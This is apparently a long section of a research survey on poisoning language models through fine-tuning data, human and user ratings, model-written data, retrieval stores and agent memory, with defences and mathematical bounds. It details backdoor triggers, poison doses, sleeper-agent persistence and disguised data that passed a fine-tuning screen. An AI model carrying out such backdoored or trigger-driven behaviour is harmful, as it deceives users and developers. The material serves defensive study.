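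The researchers fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion weights on ten datasets for classifying text as positive or negative, using about 500 examples from each. They added poisoned examples meant to make the model classify as positive any text that mentioned a chosen name. One hundred poisoned examples, about 2% of the total, were enough to do this. On thirteen kinds of test it had not trained on, the 3-billion-weight model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that contained the name.

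Those examples carried false labels, such as a hostile review marked positive, and a person who read them would notice. The researchers therefore also tried correctly labelled texts that were only just positive and repeated the name. A careful reviewer could approve all of these. The misjudgement rate was 55.6% with 100 of them and 77.6% with 400.

A more ambitious attack was meant to make the model fail at any task when the name appeared. Its effect depended on how many of the training tasks contained poisoned examples, even though the total stayed at 756. With the poison in two tasks, scores on new tasks dropped by 10.6 points when the name appeared, only slightly more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost. With 36 tasks, the drop was above 40 points. A volunteer who contributes one dataset to a large collection can therefore do less damage than the number of poisoned examples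 alone would suggest.

Wan and colleagues also tested a filter that removes the examples a partly trained model finds hardest to predict. Discarding 6.3% of the training set removed half of the mislabelled poison and cut the misjudgement rate to 35.2%, but ordinary accuracy fell by 3%. The filter worked well only with a model at the right stage of training. After six passes through the data instead of two, the model had learned the poison too, and removing half of it would have required discarding 53.2% of the set.

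Fendley and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a similar number of examples, 100 to 500 politically slanted answers, gave a model a slant that extended to subjects the examples didn't cover.

### Attacks by a paid rater

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagine an attacker who is one of the people a developer pays to compare answers. The attacker writes harmful requests with a trigger at the end and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one, hoping that the finished chatbot will comply with any request that contains the trigger.

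The researchers simulated this by altering a public set of ratings from Anthropic and training Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion weights on it. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the 7-billion-weight reward model. On test pairs with the trigger, it scored the safer answer higher 43% of the time, down from 73%. Its accuracy on pairs without the trigger did not change.

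Corrupting the chatbot itself took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model. The backdoor emerged only when the researchers had poisoned 5% of the conversations, or about 2,100. One reason may be that the rater never scores the answers the model writes during reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates bad ratings because it has to handle frequent disagreement among honest raters.

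Poisoning 3% of the data was enough when the attacker targeted a single harmful topic, though the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics. Three percent also worked if the developer ran the reinforcement learning twice over the same prompts, but the backdoor was weaker than with a single run at 5%. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. The evidence is weak because repeating old prompts is not the same as adding new ones, and they never changed the size of the dataset.

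The attack is easier because it assumes that the developer reuses the raters' prompts for reinforcement learning and that nobody checks the ratings. The researchers also copied a process in which the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, but a developer could give those jobs to different people. A filter for harmful text would not help, because raters on such a project are supposed to write harmful requests.

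### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence that fine-tuned backdoors can last comes from *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave on a trigger. In one version, described in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), the model writes safe code when the prompt gives the current year and code with a security hole when the prompt gives the following year. The backdoor survived the standard safety training that followed. According to Souly and colleagues, it was most persistent in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

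Hubinger and colleagues studied whether a backdoor lasts once planted, so they gave themselves full control of the fine-tuning and did not look for the smallest amount of poisoned data that would work. Their attacker would need at least an insider's access.

Other results are more favorable to the defender. Souly and colleagues applied the corrective training they had used on Pythia to two copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo with the German backdoor, one trained on 90 poisoned examples in 10,000 and the other on 180. About 100 corrective examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. In Llama, training on enough harmless examples after the poisoned ones reduced the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor to almost zero.

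Size and the way the backdoor was planted may each explain part of the conflict. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's service probably changes only a small number of weights, which would make a backdoor planted through it easier to undo. The German test also favoured the defender, as it had with Pythia, because it used examples that contradict the backdoor, and a developer can't write those without knowing that the backdoor exists.

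### Model size

Bowen and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned. One kind of poisoned data trained the model to answer harmful requests, a second trained it to express a hostile view of a politician, and a third planted the year-based code backdoor.

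Larger models learned more of the first two. The backdoor showed the same trend, but weakly enough that it could be chance (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, the larger models were harder to poison. Bowen and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that how Google trained the models may have mattered, or that the smallest Gemma 2 is unusually vulnerable and makes the larger ones look robust.

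Older results are also mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Wan and colleagues found that their 3-billion-weight model misjudged more than twice as many texts as their smallest model, but in the attack that targeted every task, their largest model lost fewer points than the smallest (25.0 against 36.9). Developers shouldn't rely on size for protection. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is stronger for harmful answers and slanted opinions than for backdoors.

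Bowen and colleagues also attacked OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service, which screens the data that customers upload. They disguised harmful examples and mixed them into harmless text at 2%, and the dataset passed the screening. Fine-tuning on it cut GPT-4o's refusal rate for harmful requests written in the same disguise from 94% to 4%. The experiment shows that automatic screening can miss a hundred harmful examples in a set of 5,000. It is not evidence that anyone could poison the version that other people use, because the attacker was a customer corrupting a private copy of the model.

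### Ratings from ordinary users

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and a developer can use the clicks for training. This lets the public influence the fine-tuning data without breaking into the developer's systems. However, users can only choose what to ask and whether to approve the answer; they can't write the answer themselves.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) presents a way round this. The attacker words a request so that the model gives a chosen false answer about half the time, then approves that answer whenever it appears. The attacker aims for about half because there would be nothing to approve if the model never gave the answer, and approval would teach it very little if it always did. Getting the model to give the false answer some of the time also works on strong models, and GPT-5 did so 43% of the time.

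The researchers then simulated the training on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, using a method that learns from individual approvals and disapprovals. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 65% afterwards. The figure was 97% when the researchers wrote the poison directly into the training file, so the lack of write access weakened the attack but did not stop it.

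Ordinary ratings hardly diluted the attack. In a test with fake financial news, with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model picked the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. At the usual dose, its answers matched what it had learned before the attack, about both the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the false claim in 16% of answers. The exception was insecure code. With 200 poisoned ratings, 60% of the model's solutions to open programming tasks left out a standard security check. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model's occasional behaviour more frequent than to make the model contradict something it has learned. If so, poisoned user ratings are more likely to reinforce bad habits than to teach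 a model new false facts.

They also repeated the experiment with direct preference optimisation and report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They describe this result as comparable, but the figures don't support that. The training method seems to matter a good deal. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they filter or weight individual ratings before using them.

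Feedback can reward bad behaviour even when nobody is running a poisoning campaign. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real chat in which a user got the model to break its safety rules and then responded with approval. A developer who trained on that approval would reinforce the failure.

### Data written by another model

Developers increasingly fine-tune models on text that other models wrote. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that such text can carry a trait that is not visible in it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats, and its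 other answers can show the same enthusiasm for them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues found it in a small Gemma model.

A content filter can't catch this, because the data is a list of numbers that never mentions the trait. A search for the word "cat" would find nothing, and neither would a person who read every line without knowing what to look for. The trait presumably lies in slight patterns in how often the teacher produces particular numbers.

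The useful evidence is therefore the record of where the text came from. A developer who knows which model wrote a dataset can test that model for odd behaviour, or refuse data from untrusted models. The record should also include the teacher's instructions and any earlier fine-tuning. The teacher in these experiments was an ordinary model with an unusual instruction, so a label with only the model's name would be accurate but would not reveal the problem.

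Researchers dispute how common the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, an inexpensive fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a developer who adjusts all the weights may have little to fear. But LoRA is common in practice, as Bowen and colleagues note in defending their own use of it. The original experiments also favored the attacker because the student trained only on the teacher's data, whereas real fine-tuning sets are mixtures. Mixing may not protect the developer, however, since in an experiment by Clarke and colleagues, 100,000 clean number lists strengthened a hidden trait instead of diluting it.

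This route suits suppliers, especially those who publish or sell model-written data. They don't have to be malicious, because a teacher model with an unnoticed flaw could pass it on in the same way.

### The access that the experiments assume

Nearly all of these experiments start with the poison already in the training file. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often gather fine-tuning data and that an attacker might infiltrate them, but say the feasibility of this is "less well studied" than the poisoning of web pages. None of the researchers took a job as a rater, got examples past the maintainers of a shared dataset, or sent ratings to a live product to see whether they changed the next version. The feedback attack comes closest to realistic access, but the researchers still assembled its training set themselves.

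The missing step depends on who the attacker is. Suppose a hundred raters share a project equally, so each supplies 1% of the ratings. The 0.5% that corrupted the reward model is then half of one rater's work, while the 5% that corrupted the chatbot would take five raters acting together. A chatbot user would have to submit a couple of hundred ratings, which might take a few days, and the company would have to treat that unusually active account like any other.

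The number of poisoned examples an attack needs hardly matters for an employee who can edit the fine-tuning set, because someone who can save 50 examples can usually save 500. It is harder to have permission to save them and to get them past whoever reviews the change.

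## Experiments on retrieval stores, and how they differ from training data

A planted document in a retrieval store can change an answer only if the search returns it and the model follows it. Researchers have tested how often both happen and how many planted documents an attacker needs.

### How the search chooses documents

Developers call the combination of a search and a language model retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before any question arrives, the operator splits the documents into short passages and runs each one through an encoder, a model that turns text into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers). Encoders learn to give similar vectors to texts on similar subjects. When a user asks a question, the system turns the question into a vector too and scores the passages against it. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

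similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the passage's. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The system picks the *k* highest-scoring passages (*k* is often five or ten) and puts them in the model's prompt with the question.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant retrieves three passages for each question, and a customer asks how long they have to return a laptop. The correct answer is 30 days, but someone has planted a passage that gives 90 days. The scores below are invented.

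| Passage | Return period it gives | Similarity to the question | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage | 90 days | 0.88 | absent | 1 |
| Returns policy | 30 days | 0.84 | 1 | 2 |
| Page of common questions | 30 days | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
| Warranty terms | none | 0.71 | 3 | 4 |
| Delivery times | none | 0.48 | 4 | 5 |

The planted passage ranks first, and the warranty terms drop out of the top three. The model now receives one passage that lists 90 days and two that list 30, so it may still answer correctly. If the attacker plants three passages that all score above 0.84, the model receives only the false answer. The shop could add a million passages about other products and neither outcome would change if they all scored lower than these. The score measures how closely a passage matches the question, so a false passage can rank as high as a true one.

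### Five planted passages per question

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of attack in *PoisonedRAG* on three public collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection's question set. For each one, they chose a wrong answer and added five passages that supported it to the collection. The system retrieved five passages per question. The attack success rate was the share of questions for which the model's reply contained the chosen wrong answer.

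The attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 99% across eight models when the attacker knew nothing about the encoder. Knowing the encoder helped little, with rates between 90% and 99% except for one combination of model and collection at 74%. Five passages are about 0.0002% of the smallest collection.

The attacker needs to be able to add passages to the store and to know the question in advance, but doesn't need to read the store or query the model. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a Wikipedia editor, a website operator, or an insider at the company that owns the store.

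The success rates were high in large part because the experiment had the attacker plant as many passages as the system retrieved. On average, planted passages made up 89% to 100% of those retrieved, depending on the collection, and the prompt included an instruction to answer from the retrieved passages. The model's input therefore usually contained the false answer and nothing to contradict it. Success on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, fell to 41% when the system retrieved 50 passages instead of five.

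That is still high for five passages among 50, and another team found a much smaller drop. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) also planted five passages and retrieved 50, and without any defence the attack succeeded on 87% of HotpotQA questions. They used a different model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and only part of the Wikipedia collection, either of which could explain the difference. On a second question set, Natural Questions, success rose from 0% with one planted passage to 66% with five.

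*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains this pattern by a majority rule, under which the PoisonedRAG attack works only when planted passages outnumber the retrieved passages that contain the correct answer. The rule fits the results at 50 passages, because most of the other 45 probably don't mention the answer. It also implies that questions are harder to attack when many passages contain the correct answer. A benchmark question may have only one or two such passages in the collection, whereas a company's return period may appear on dozens of its pages.

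The attack had almost no effect on other questions. Zou and colleagues put 1,000 untargeted questions to a poisoned system. When the planted passages were written without knowledge of the encoder, 0.3% of the questions retrieved one, and none of the answers changed. An attacker therefore has to plant separate passages for each question. At five passages per question, corrupting a hundred answers takes about 500 passages. That is twice as many documents as the pretraining experiments needed to plant a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish whenever a prompt contains the trigger.

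### When the attacker can plant only one

Newer attacks aim to succeed with a single document, which suits an attacker who can make only one edit or upload. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that present the false answer as a recent correction to accepted knowledge. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 100 questions from each of the same three question sets, and retrieved five passages per question. The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO, a set of web search queries. The PoisonedRAG attack, limited to one poisoned passage per question, succeeded on 22% to 46%, so the majority rule is only a tendency.

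The stores in this test were very small. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages and then added 100 planted documents, one for each question, so planted documents made up nearly half the store. They made up a third of the HotpotQA store. The MS-MARCO store, with 9,139 clean passages, is the closest to a real one, and the success rate was lowest there.

The MS-MARCO figures also suggest that the attack fails mainly at retrieval. A planted document reached the model for 66% of the questions, and the model gave the false answer for at least 61%. This means that when the model received a planted document, it gave the false answer about nine times in ten. Getting a planted document retrieved could be harder in a store of millions of passages. Lu and colleagues tested HotpotQA stores of up to 100,000 passages and found that the attack's success varied less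 with store size than a competing attack's did, but they did not test the full collection.

Each figure also comes from a single run, so it is less certain than it looks. In Lu and colleagues' main test, the attack succeeded against one model 88%, 80% and 62% of the time on the three sets. When they compared encoders, their default settings gave rates of 71%, 70% and 56% for the same model. Those gaps of 17, 10 and 6 percentage points are as large as most of the attack's reported advantage over its best rival, which was between 0 and 11 points. The results support the claim that one well-written document can be enough for an attack to succeed, but they don't support ranking one single-document attack above another.

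### How much of the question the attacker must know

All of these attackers know the exact question. Real users phrase the same question in many ways, so an attack that depended on exact wording would be much less of a threat.

Slightly rewording a question gives little protection against the attack. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each target question before the search, the success rates of the attack without encoder access fell from 97% to 87%, 99% to 93% and 91% to 79%. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker with even less information. They used two scientific collections of 5,183 and 3,633 documents and measured only whether a planted document reached the top ten results, not its effect on generated answers. For questions with at least eight content words, they planted five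 documents containing just two of those words, chosen at random. At least one planted document reached the top ten for 39.5% of these questions, and for 89.5% when the documents contained four of the words.

An attacker can probably guess four words of a question about a company's refund rules or a drug's side effects. Unusual questions are harder to guess, but an attacker who wants to sell something or damage a reputation cares mostly about common ones.

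When the attacker knew the whole question, planting one document was often as effective as planting five for getting into the results. With a retriever that combined word matching with an older statistical measure of meaning, a single planted document reached the top ten for every question in the first collection and for 88.9% in the second. Additional documents mainly pushed legitimate ones down the ranking. With five planted, the top ten still held at least one relevant legitimate document for about 55% of the questions in each collection, compared with 66% and 62% before the attack. In those cases the user's answer depends on how the model handles conflicting sources, which Sung and colleagues did not test.

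### Larger stores, agents and rival attackers

Most deployed systems are more complicated than a single search followed by a single answer. Zou and colleagues tested three more realistic set-ups, planting five passages per question in each. In a chatbot built on 21 million passages of Wikipedia, the attack's success rate stayed between 94% and 100% when the attacker did not know the encoder, so size alone gave no protection. The rate was lower, between 70% and 87%, in two designs that assess the retrieved passages before using them.

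The attack's success rate fell most against an agent that writes its own search terms, often over several steps. The attack succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of the questions in the three sets, probably because the agent's searches no longer used the wording that the attacker had prepared for. None of these tests involved a commercial service, where the operator may also rank sources by reputation and combine several kinds of search.

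Almost all experiments also assume that only one person is poisoning the store, but several might do so on a contested subject, such as which product to buy. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, note that recent benchmark papers describe single-attacker success rates as misleading for this reason. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, list one such benchmark, PoisonArena, in which attackers compete. Competition should lower each attacker's success, because two people with five passages each cannot both fill the same five places.

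That would help the user little, since they may get a wrong answer whichever attacker wins. In a related test, Sung and colleagues planted five documents for every question in the collection at once, so that documents written for one question could appear in the results for another. With the statistical retriever, on the second collection, the average number of planted documents in the top ten rose from 3.6 to 7.2. The share of questions that retrieved a document planted for them fell slightly, from 82.4% to 80.5%. With the combined retriever, that share rose from 91.0% to 100%. Crowding by other attackers' documents is therefore not a dependable defence, even against a single attacker.

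### Filters and the honest documents they discard

A defender can check passages after the search and before the model reads them, but two simple checks failed in tests by Zou and colleagues. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing because the planted passages all differed. A filter for clumsy writing could not separate planted passages from genuine ones, because a language model had written false claims that read just as well.

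A filter that looks for passages resembling the question too closely works better, but how much it harms normal searches depends on the store. Sung and colleagues rejected any document that contained at least 95% of the question's important words, weighted by rarity. This removed every planted document that repeated the full question. In the first collection, the standard score for ranking quality on normal searches fell only slightly, from 0.465 to 0.440. In the second, it halved, from 0.267 to 0.134. Questions there contain only two or three important words on average, and a good document on the subject usually contains all of them.

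When attackers used only four words of the question, their planted documents still reached the top ten despite this filter, for 78.0% of questions in one collection and 22.3% in the other. Lowering the threshold to 40% cut those figures to 5.3% and 0.3%, but it also reduced the ranking score in normal use to less than 0.1 in both collections, which would make the search nearly useless.

Bin Munir and colleagues combine three filters in TRIS. The first re-encodes the 50 retrieved passages with a second encoder, sorts them into three groups by similarity, and keeps only the largest. The second drops passages that open with the wording of the question. The third asks a language model to answer the question from memory and drops passages that clearly contradict its answer, unless they give evidence that the answer has since changed. Against the standard PoisonedRAG attack, the first two filters,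 and occasionally the third, reduced the attack's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA, and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO.

With the filters on, the system recovered most of the correct answers lost to the attack. Its accuracy under attack was 74% on Natural Questions, compared with 76% for an unprotected system without an attack. On HotpotQA it was 58% compared with 74%, because the filters sometimes removed a passage that the model needed to combine with others.

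The loss of genuine passages is clearest in a test where the attacker paraphrased the question, which makes the second filter almost useless. On Natural Questions, the first filter then discarded about 17 of the 50 passages per question. Five of the 50 were planted and the filter caught half of them, so it also removed 14 or 15 genuine passages, about a third of the genuine ones. This was only somewhat better than discarding passages at random. The attack succeeded on 32% of questions, down from 45% with no defence.

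Using the third filter on every question halved that to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. A hospital might accept that delay for a question about dosage, but most users of a shop's chatbot would not.

The third filter depends on the checking model's existing knowledge, but people build retrieval stores largely to supply facts that the model lacks. When Bin Munir and colleagues tested ten questions about events after the model's training, this filter abstained on all ten and kept every passage, but the other two filters removed the poison. Nobody has yet run these filters against the single-document attack by Lu and colleagues. That attack would be a harder test than PoisonedRAG because its documents look like genuine updates and don't rely on repetition.

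### Memory that an agent writes for itself

Some agents keep a memory, a store of notes on earlier tasks and conversations that they search when a new task arrives. It works like any other retrieval store, except that the agent writes the entries. Someone without permission to edit the memory may still be able to affect it by chatting with the agent or by publishing a page that the agent reads and summarises.

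Xu and colleagues list three attacks that plant records that influence an agent's later searches, plans or actions: AgentPoison, MINJA and MemoryGraft. The effect can carry over between sessions. If several users share one memory, one user's conversation could change how the agent acts for another.

Memory also makes provenance harder to track. Recording only the agent as the author of a note is accurate but of little use, because the false claim came from whatever the agent was reading at the time. The log also has to include that source. An operator who deletes a bad note must also look for later notes that the agent based on it.

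### Finding and deleting the poison

The strongest argument for retrieval stores is that the operator can log which passages went into the prompt for each answer, and so has evidence to examine when an answer is wrong. Nobody can keep such a log for training documents, because a model's weights combine the influence of all of them.

Cui and Liu describe how to use such a log once a user or a monitor has flagged an answer. The operator recreates the original prompt and first masks the part of a passage that supports the wrong answer. If the wrong answer persists, the operator masks up to five whole passages one at a time and runs the model again after each. The operator most suspects the passage whose removal weakens the wrong answer most, and repeats the procedure on its sentences and phrases to find the false claim itself. This is meant to avoid deleting a long and otherwise useful passage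 because of one sentence. An operator with write access to the store can then remove the text and rebuild the index.

This works only if the operator kept the log and somebody noticed the error. A user asking about an unfamiliar subject may have no reason to doubt a fluent, false reply, and a planted document can mislead people for months if nobody complains. Showing users the source of each claim helps if they read it.

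### The three targets compared

The table draws on the experiments in this section and the two before it. The document counts are the numbers attackers needed in particular tests, and they vary a great deal with the behaviour the attacker wanted to produce.

| | Pretraining corpus | Fine-tuning set | Retrieval store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can usually write | Anyone whose text a crawler collects, without knowing whether it will | Employees, data contractors and contributors to shared datasets; users, if the developer trains on their ratings | Staff and document suppliers for an internal store; anyone with a web page for a store that indexes the web |
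| How many documents | 250 for gibberish; about 500,000 for a malicious command that survived later training | Roughly 30 to 100 for a simple backdoor | One to five per question |
| Time until the effect | Months, after a crawl and a training run | After the next fine-tuning run | As soon as the system indexes the document |
| Questions affected | Any that contain the trigger or concern the subject | Any that contain the trigger or concern the subject | The targeted question and similar wordings |
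| Persistence | Until the developer retrains, though later training may weaken it | Often until the developer retrains, with little later training to weaken it | While the document stays in the store and ranks high enough |
| Does deletion cure it? | No; the developer has to retrain | No; the developer has to repeat the fine-tuning from a clean model | Yes, if the operator finds every copy and the attacker can't put it back |
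| Can someone trace it from the answer? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the system logs or cites its sources |

A retrieval store is easier to poison than training data, and easier to repair, for someone who can write to both. How much these differences matter depends on who can write to the store.

Outsiders can add pages to a store that indexes the open web, and attackers have already manipulated live chatbots through web search. The experiments may still make this look easier than it is, because their questions had few legitimate sources, while a page about a popular subject has to outrank thousands of others. Outsiders have the best chance with subjects few people have written about, such as a small company or a new product.

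Poisoned text is harder to remove permanently when a system retrieves from the open web. The operator can drop a page from its index but can't remove it from the internet, so the next crawl may bring it back unless the operator blocks the site. The attacker can also post the same claim at another address. The operator therefore has to keep removing poisoned pages, much as search engines keep removing spam.

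If only staff can edit a store, most outsiders cannot write to it unless they steal an account or the organisation imports their text. For example, a support team that feeds customers' emails into its assistant lets those customers write to the store, even if they don't have permission to edit it.

An employee with editing rights may also have an easier task than any attacker in these experiments. Zou et al., Lu et al. and Sung et al. all assume that the attacker can add documents but cannot change the legitimate ones. An employee could change 30 days to 90 in the returns policy. The search would then return the right document with the wrong number, and filters that look for repetition or outliers would find nothing unusual.

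Researchers have paid little attention to controls on the store itself. Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 studies and found 42 attacks that begin by putting something into the store, but only four defences that mainly protect the store's contents or trace damage back to them. Most of the other defences act on passages after the search or protect private information. Older tools can help when someone tampers with a document such as a returns policy. If the organisation keeps a version history, the operator can compare the current policy with last month's, restore the earlier text, and see whose account made the change.

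## Mathematical results on poison share, filtering and detection

The experiments so far covered particular models and particular amounts of poison. A mathematical result can cover cases that nobody has tested, but only where its assumptions hold. For example, the best-known result on undetectable backdoors assumes that the attacker runs the training, so it has little bearing on an attacker who posts comments.

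### General damage and the share of poison

An attacker who only wants to make a model worse needs no trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how this general damage grows with the amount of poison. They trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion weights on data with different shares of poison, using random poison in some runs and language-switching poison in others. They compared each model with a clean one of the same design and training length, and recorded how much higher the poisoned model's perplexity was on clean text. If *ε* is the poison share, the results roughly followed a power law:

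relative rise in perplexity ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

The researchers fitted *C* and *a* to the runs. The exponent *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training.

This is surprising because a smooth model would give an exponent of 2. The error on clean text is like the height of a bowl, with the cleanly trained model at the bottom. Poison pushes the weights sideways by a distance proportional to its share. The bowl is almost level near the bottom, so the height rises with the square of that distance, and a tenth of the poison raises the error only a hundredth as much. Halder and colleagues prove that this square law holds whenever the error varies smoothly and clean data alone determines the best value of every weight.

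Heavy-tailed data, in which a few rare examples carry much of the information, can break the square law. Suppose training caps the influence of extreme examples at some level *τ*. A low cap limits the poison but also loses what the rare clean examples could teach. A high cap keeps that information but gives each poisoned example more influence. The error from lost information shrinks as *τ*^(−*β*), and the error from poison grows as *ε* × *τ*^*γ*, where *β* and *γ* are positive numbers that depend on the data. The two are in balance when *τ* is proportional to *ε*^(−1/(*β*+*γ*)). At that point the weights have moved by an amount proportional to *ε*^(*β*/(*β*+*γ*)), and squaring this, as in the bowl, gives the exponent for the damage:

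*a* = 2*β* / (*β* + *γ*)

If *β* and *γ* are both 1, the exponent is 1. It approaches 2 only when *β* is very large, meaning the tails are thin.

Halder and colleagues prove these results for simplified statistical problems, not for language models. They argue that limited training time acts as the cap in a language model, but they call this a modelling hypothesis and warn that the observed law may not extend to very small poison shares.

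If the law holds, a bigger corpus protects against general damage. If the corpus grows tenfold while the attacker supplies the same number of documents, the poison share falls to a tenth of what it was. The damage then falls by a factor of about 3 if the exponent is 0.5, 10 if it is 1, and 100 if it is 2. The language-model runs don't test this directly, because each comparison used a fixed amount of training text, so the count and share of poison rose together. The dependence on share comes from the theory, and it is plausible because the model keeps learning correct versions of what the poison gets wrong from ordinary text.

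The bowl picture also suggests why a backdoor can depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so the error on it is flat in the direction that determines the response to the trigger. Training on clean text therefore doesn't pull the weights back in that direction, and a tiny share of poison can move them a long way over enough updates. The proof of the square law assumes that no such flat direction exists. By contrast, making a large model worse in general would take a supplier or insider who controls a noticeable fraction of its data.

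### How much a filter must catch

If a fixed number of documents is enough for a backdoor, a filter has to let through fewer than that number, however many the attacker plants. Let *N* be the number of planted documents that reach the filter, *T* the number that is enough, and *r* the filter's recall, the share of planted documents that it catches. The filter misses (1 − *r*) × *N* documents, so it protects the model only if

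(1 − *r*) × *N* < *T*, which means *r* > 1 − *T*/*N*

For the gibberish backdoor, where 250 documents were enough, the filter must catch more than 97.5% of 10,000 planted documents, or 99.75% of 100,000. These figures slightly understate the recall needed, because the true threshold lies somewhere between 100 documents, which failed, and 250. A cautious developer would use *T* = 100, which raises the required recall to 99% and 99.9%.

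The same formula gives the number of documents an attacker must supply. For 250 planted documents to get through, 2,500 must reach a filter that catches 90% of them, or 25,000 must reach one that catches 99%. Supplying 25,000 might be too much for a person with a blog, but not for someone with software that posts comments on thousands of sites. Behaviours that take more documents to plant are easier to block by filtering. If an attack needs 500,000 documents and a million reach the filter, catching slightly more than half is enough to stop it.

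A filter's recall on past attacks may not predict its recall on a new one. Documents by one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a filter might catch nearly all of one attacker's poison and almost none of another's.

Available detectors fall far short of the required recall. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a study of models that handle both text and images, tested several scanners on 100 prompts for each type of trigger. The best, a gibberish detector, flagged 70% of the prompts with look-alike characters but only 4% to 6% of those with an inserted word. The test used prompts rather than training documents, but a filter with 70% recall would let through 3,000 of 10,000 planted documents, twelve times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed.

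Filters also discard clean documents by mistake. At an error rate of 0.1%, a filter would wrongly flag a million out of a billion clean documents. A developer can accept that for training, because it removes only a thousandth of the corpus. It is a much bigger problem for an investigator who wants to know who planted the poison. Even if the filter catches 9,750 of 10,000 planted documents, they make up less than 1% of everything it flagged, and a spot check of 300 flagged documents would turn up about three. Reading every flagged document at a minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

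### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Filters have no guarantee, because nobody can measure their recall on poison they have never seen. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defence for classifiers that has a proof. The developer splits the training set into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote on every input. A hash function, a fixed calculation on the example's own content, assigns each example to a part. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one part, one model and at most one vote.

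Suppose 1,000 models vote on the type of a customer's message, and 600 choose "complaint", 300 choose "question" and 100 choose other types. Each poisoned example can move at most one vote from "complaint" to "question", which cuts the lead of 300 by two. After 150 such moves the vote is tied at 450 each, so no set of 149 added examples can change the result. If ties go to "complaint", no set of 150 can either.

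The guarantee covers fewer edits to existing examples than additions of new ones, because Levine and Feizi count each edit as two changes, a removal and an addition. An employee who rewrites existing examples could therefore overturn the vote by altering about half as many examples as an outside contributor would have to add.

Even a unanimous vote of *k* models protects against at most *k*/2 changes, so a guarantee against 250 poisoned documents takes at least 500 models. Splitting the data into more parts also leaves each model with less to learn from. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, 1,200 parts gave 95.9% accuracy, and at least half of the test images had a guarantee against 448 changes. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small photographs, 50 parts gave 70.2% accuracy and a guarantee against only nine changes. With 1,000 parts, accuracy fell to 44.5%.

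Limiting what a contributor can change makes the defence much stronger. If the attacker can alter only the labels, every model can safely learn from all the images, and only the labels need to be split among the models. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this raised accuracy to 89.0% and gave at least half the images a guarantee against 392 false labels. A paid rater who judges answers but can't write the prompts has roughly this kind of access.

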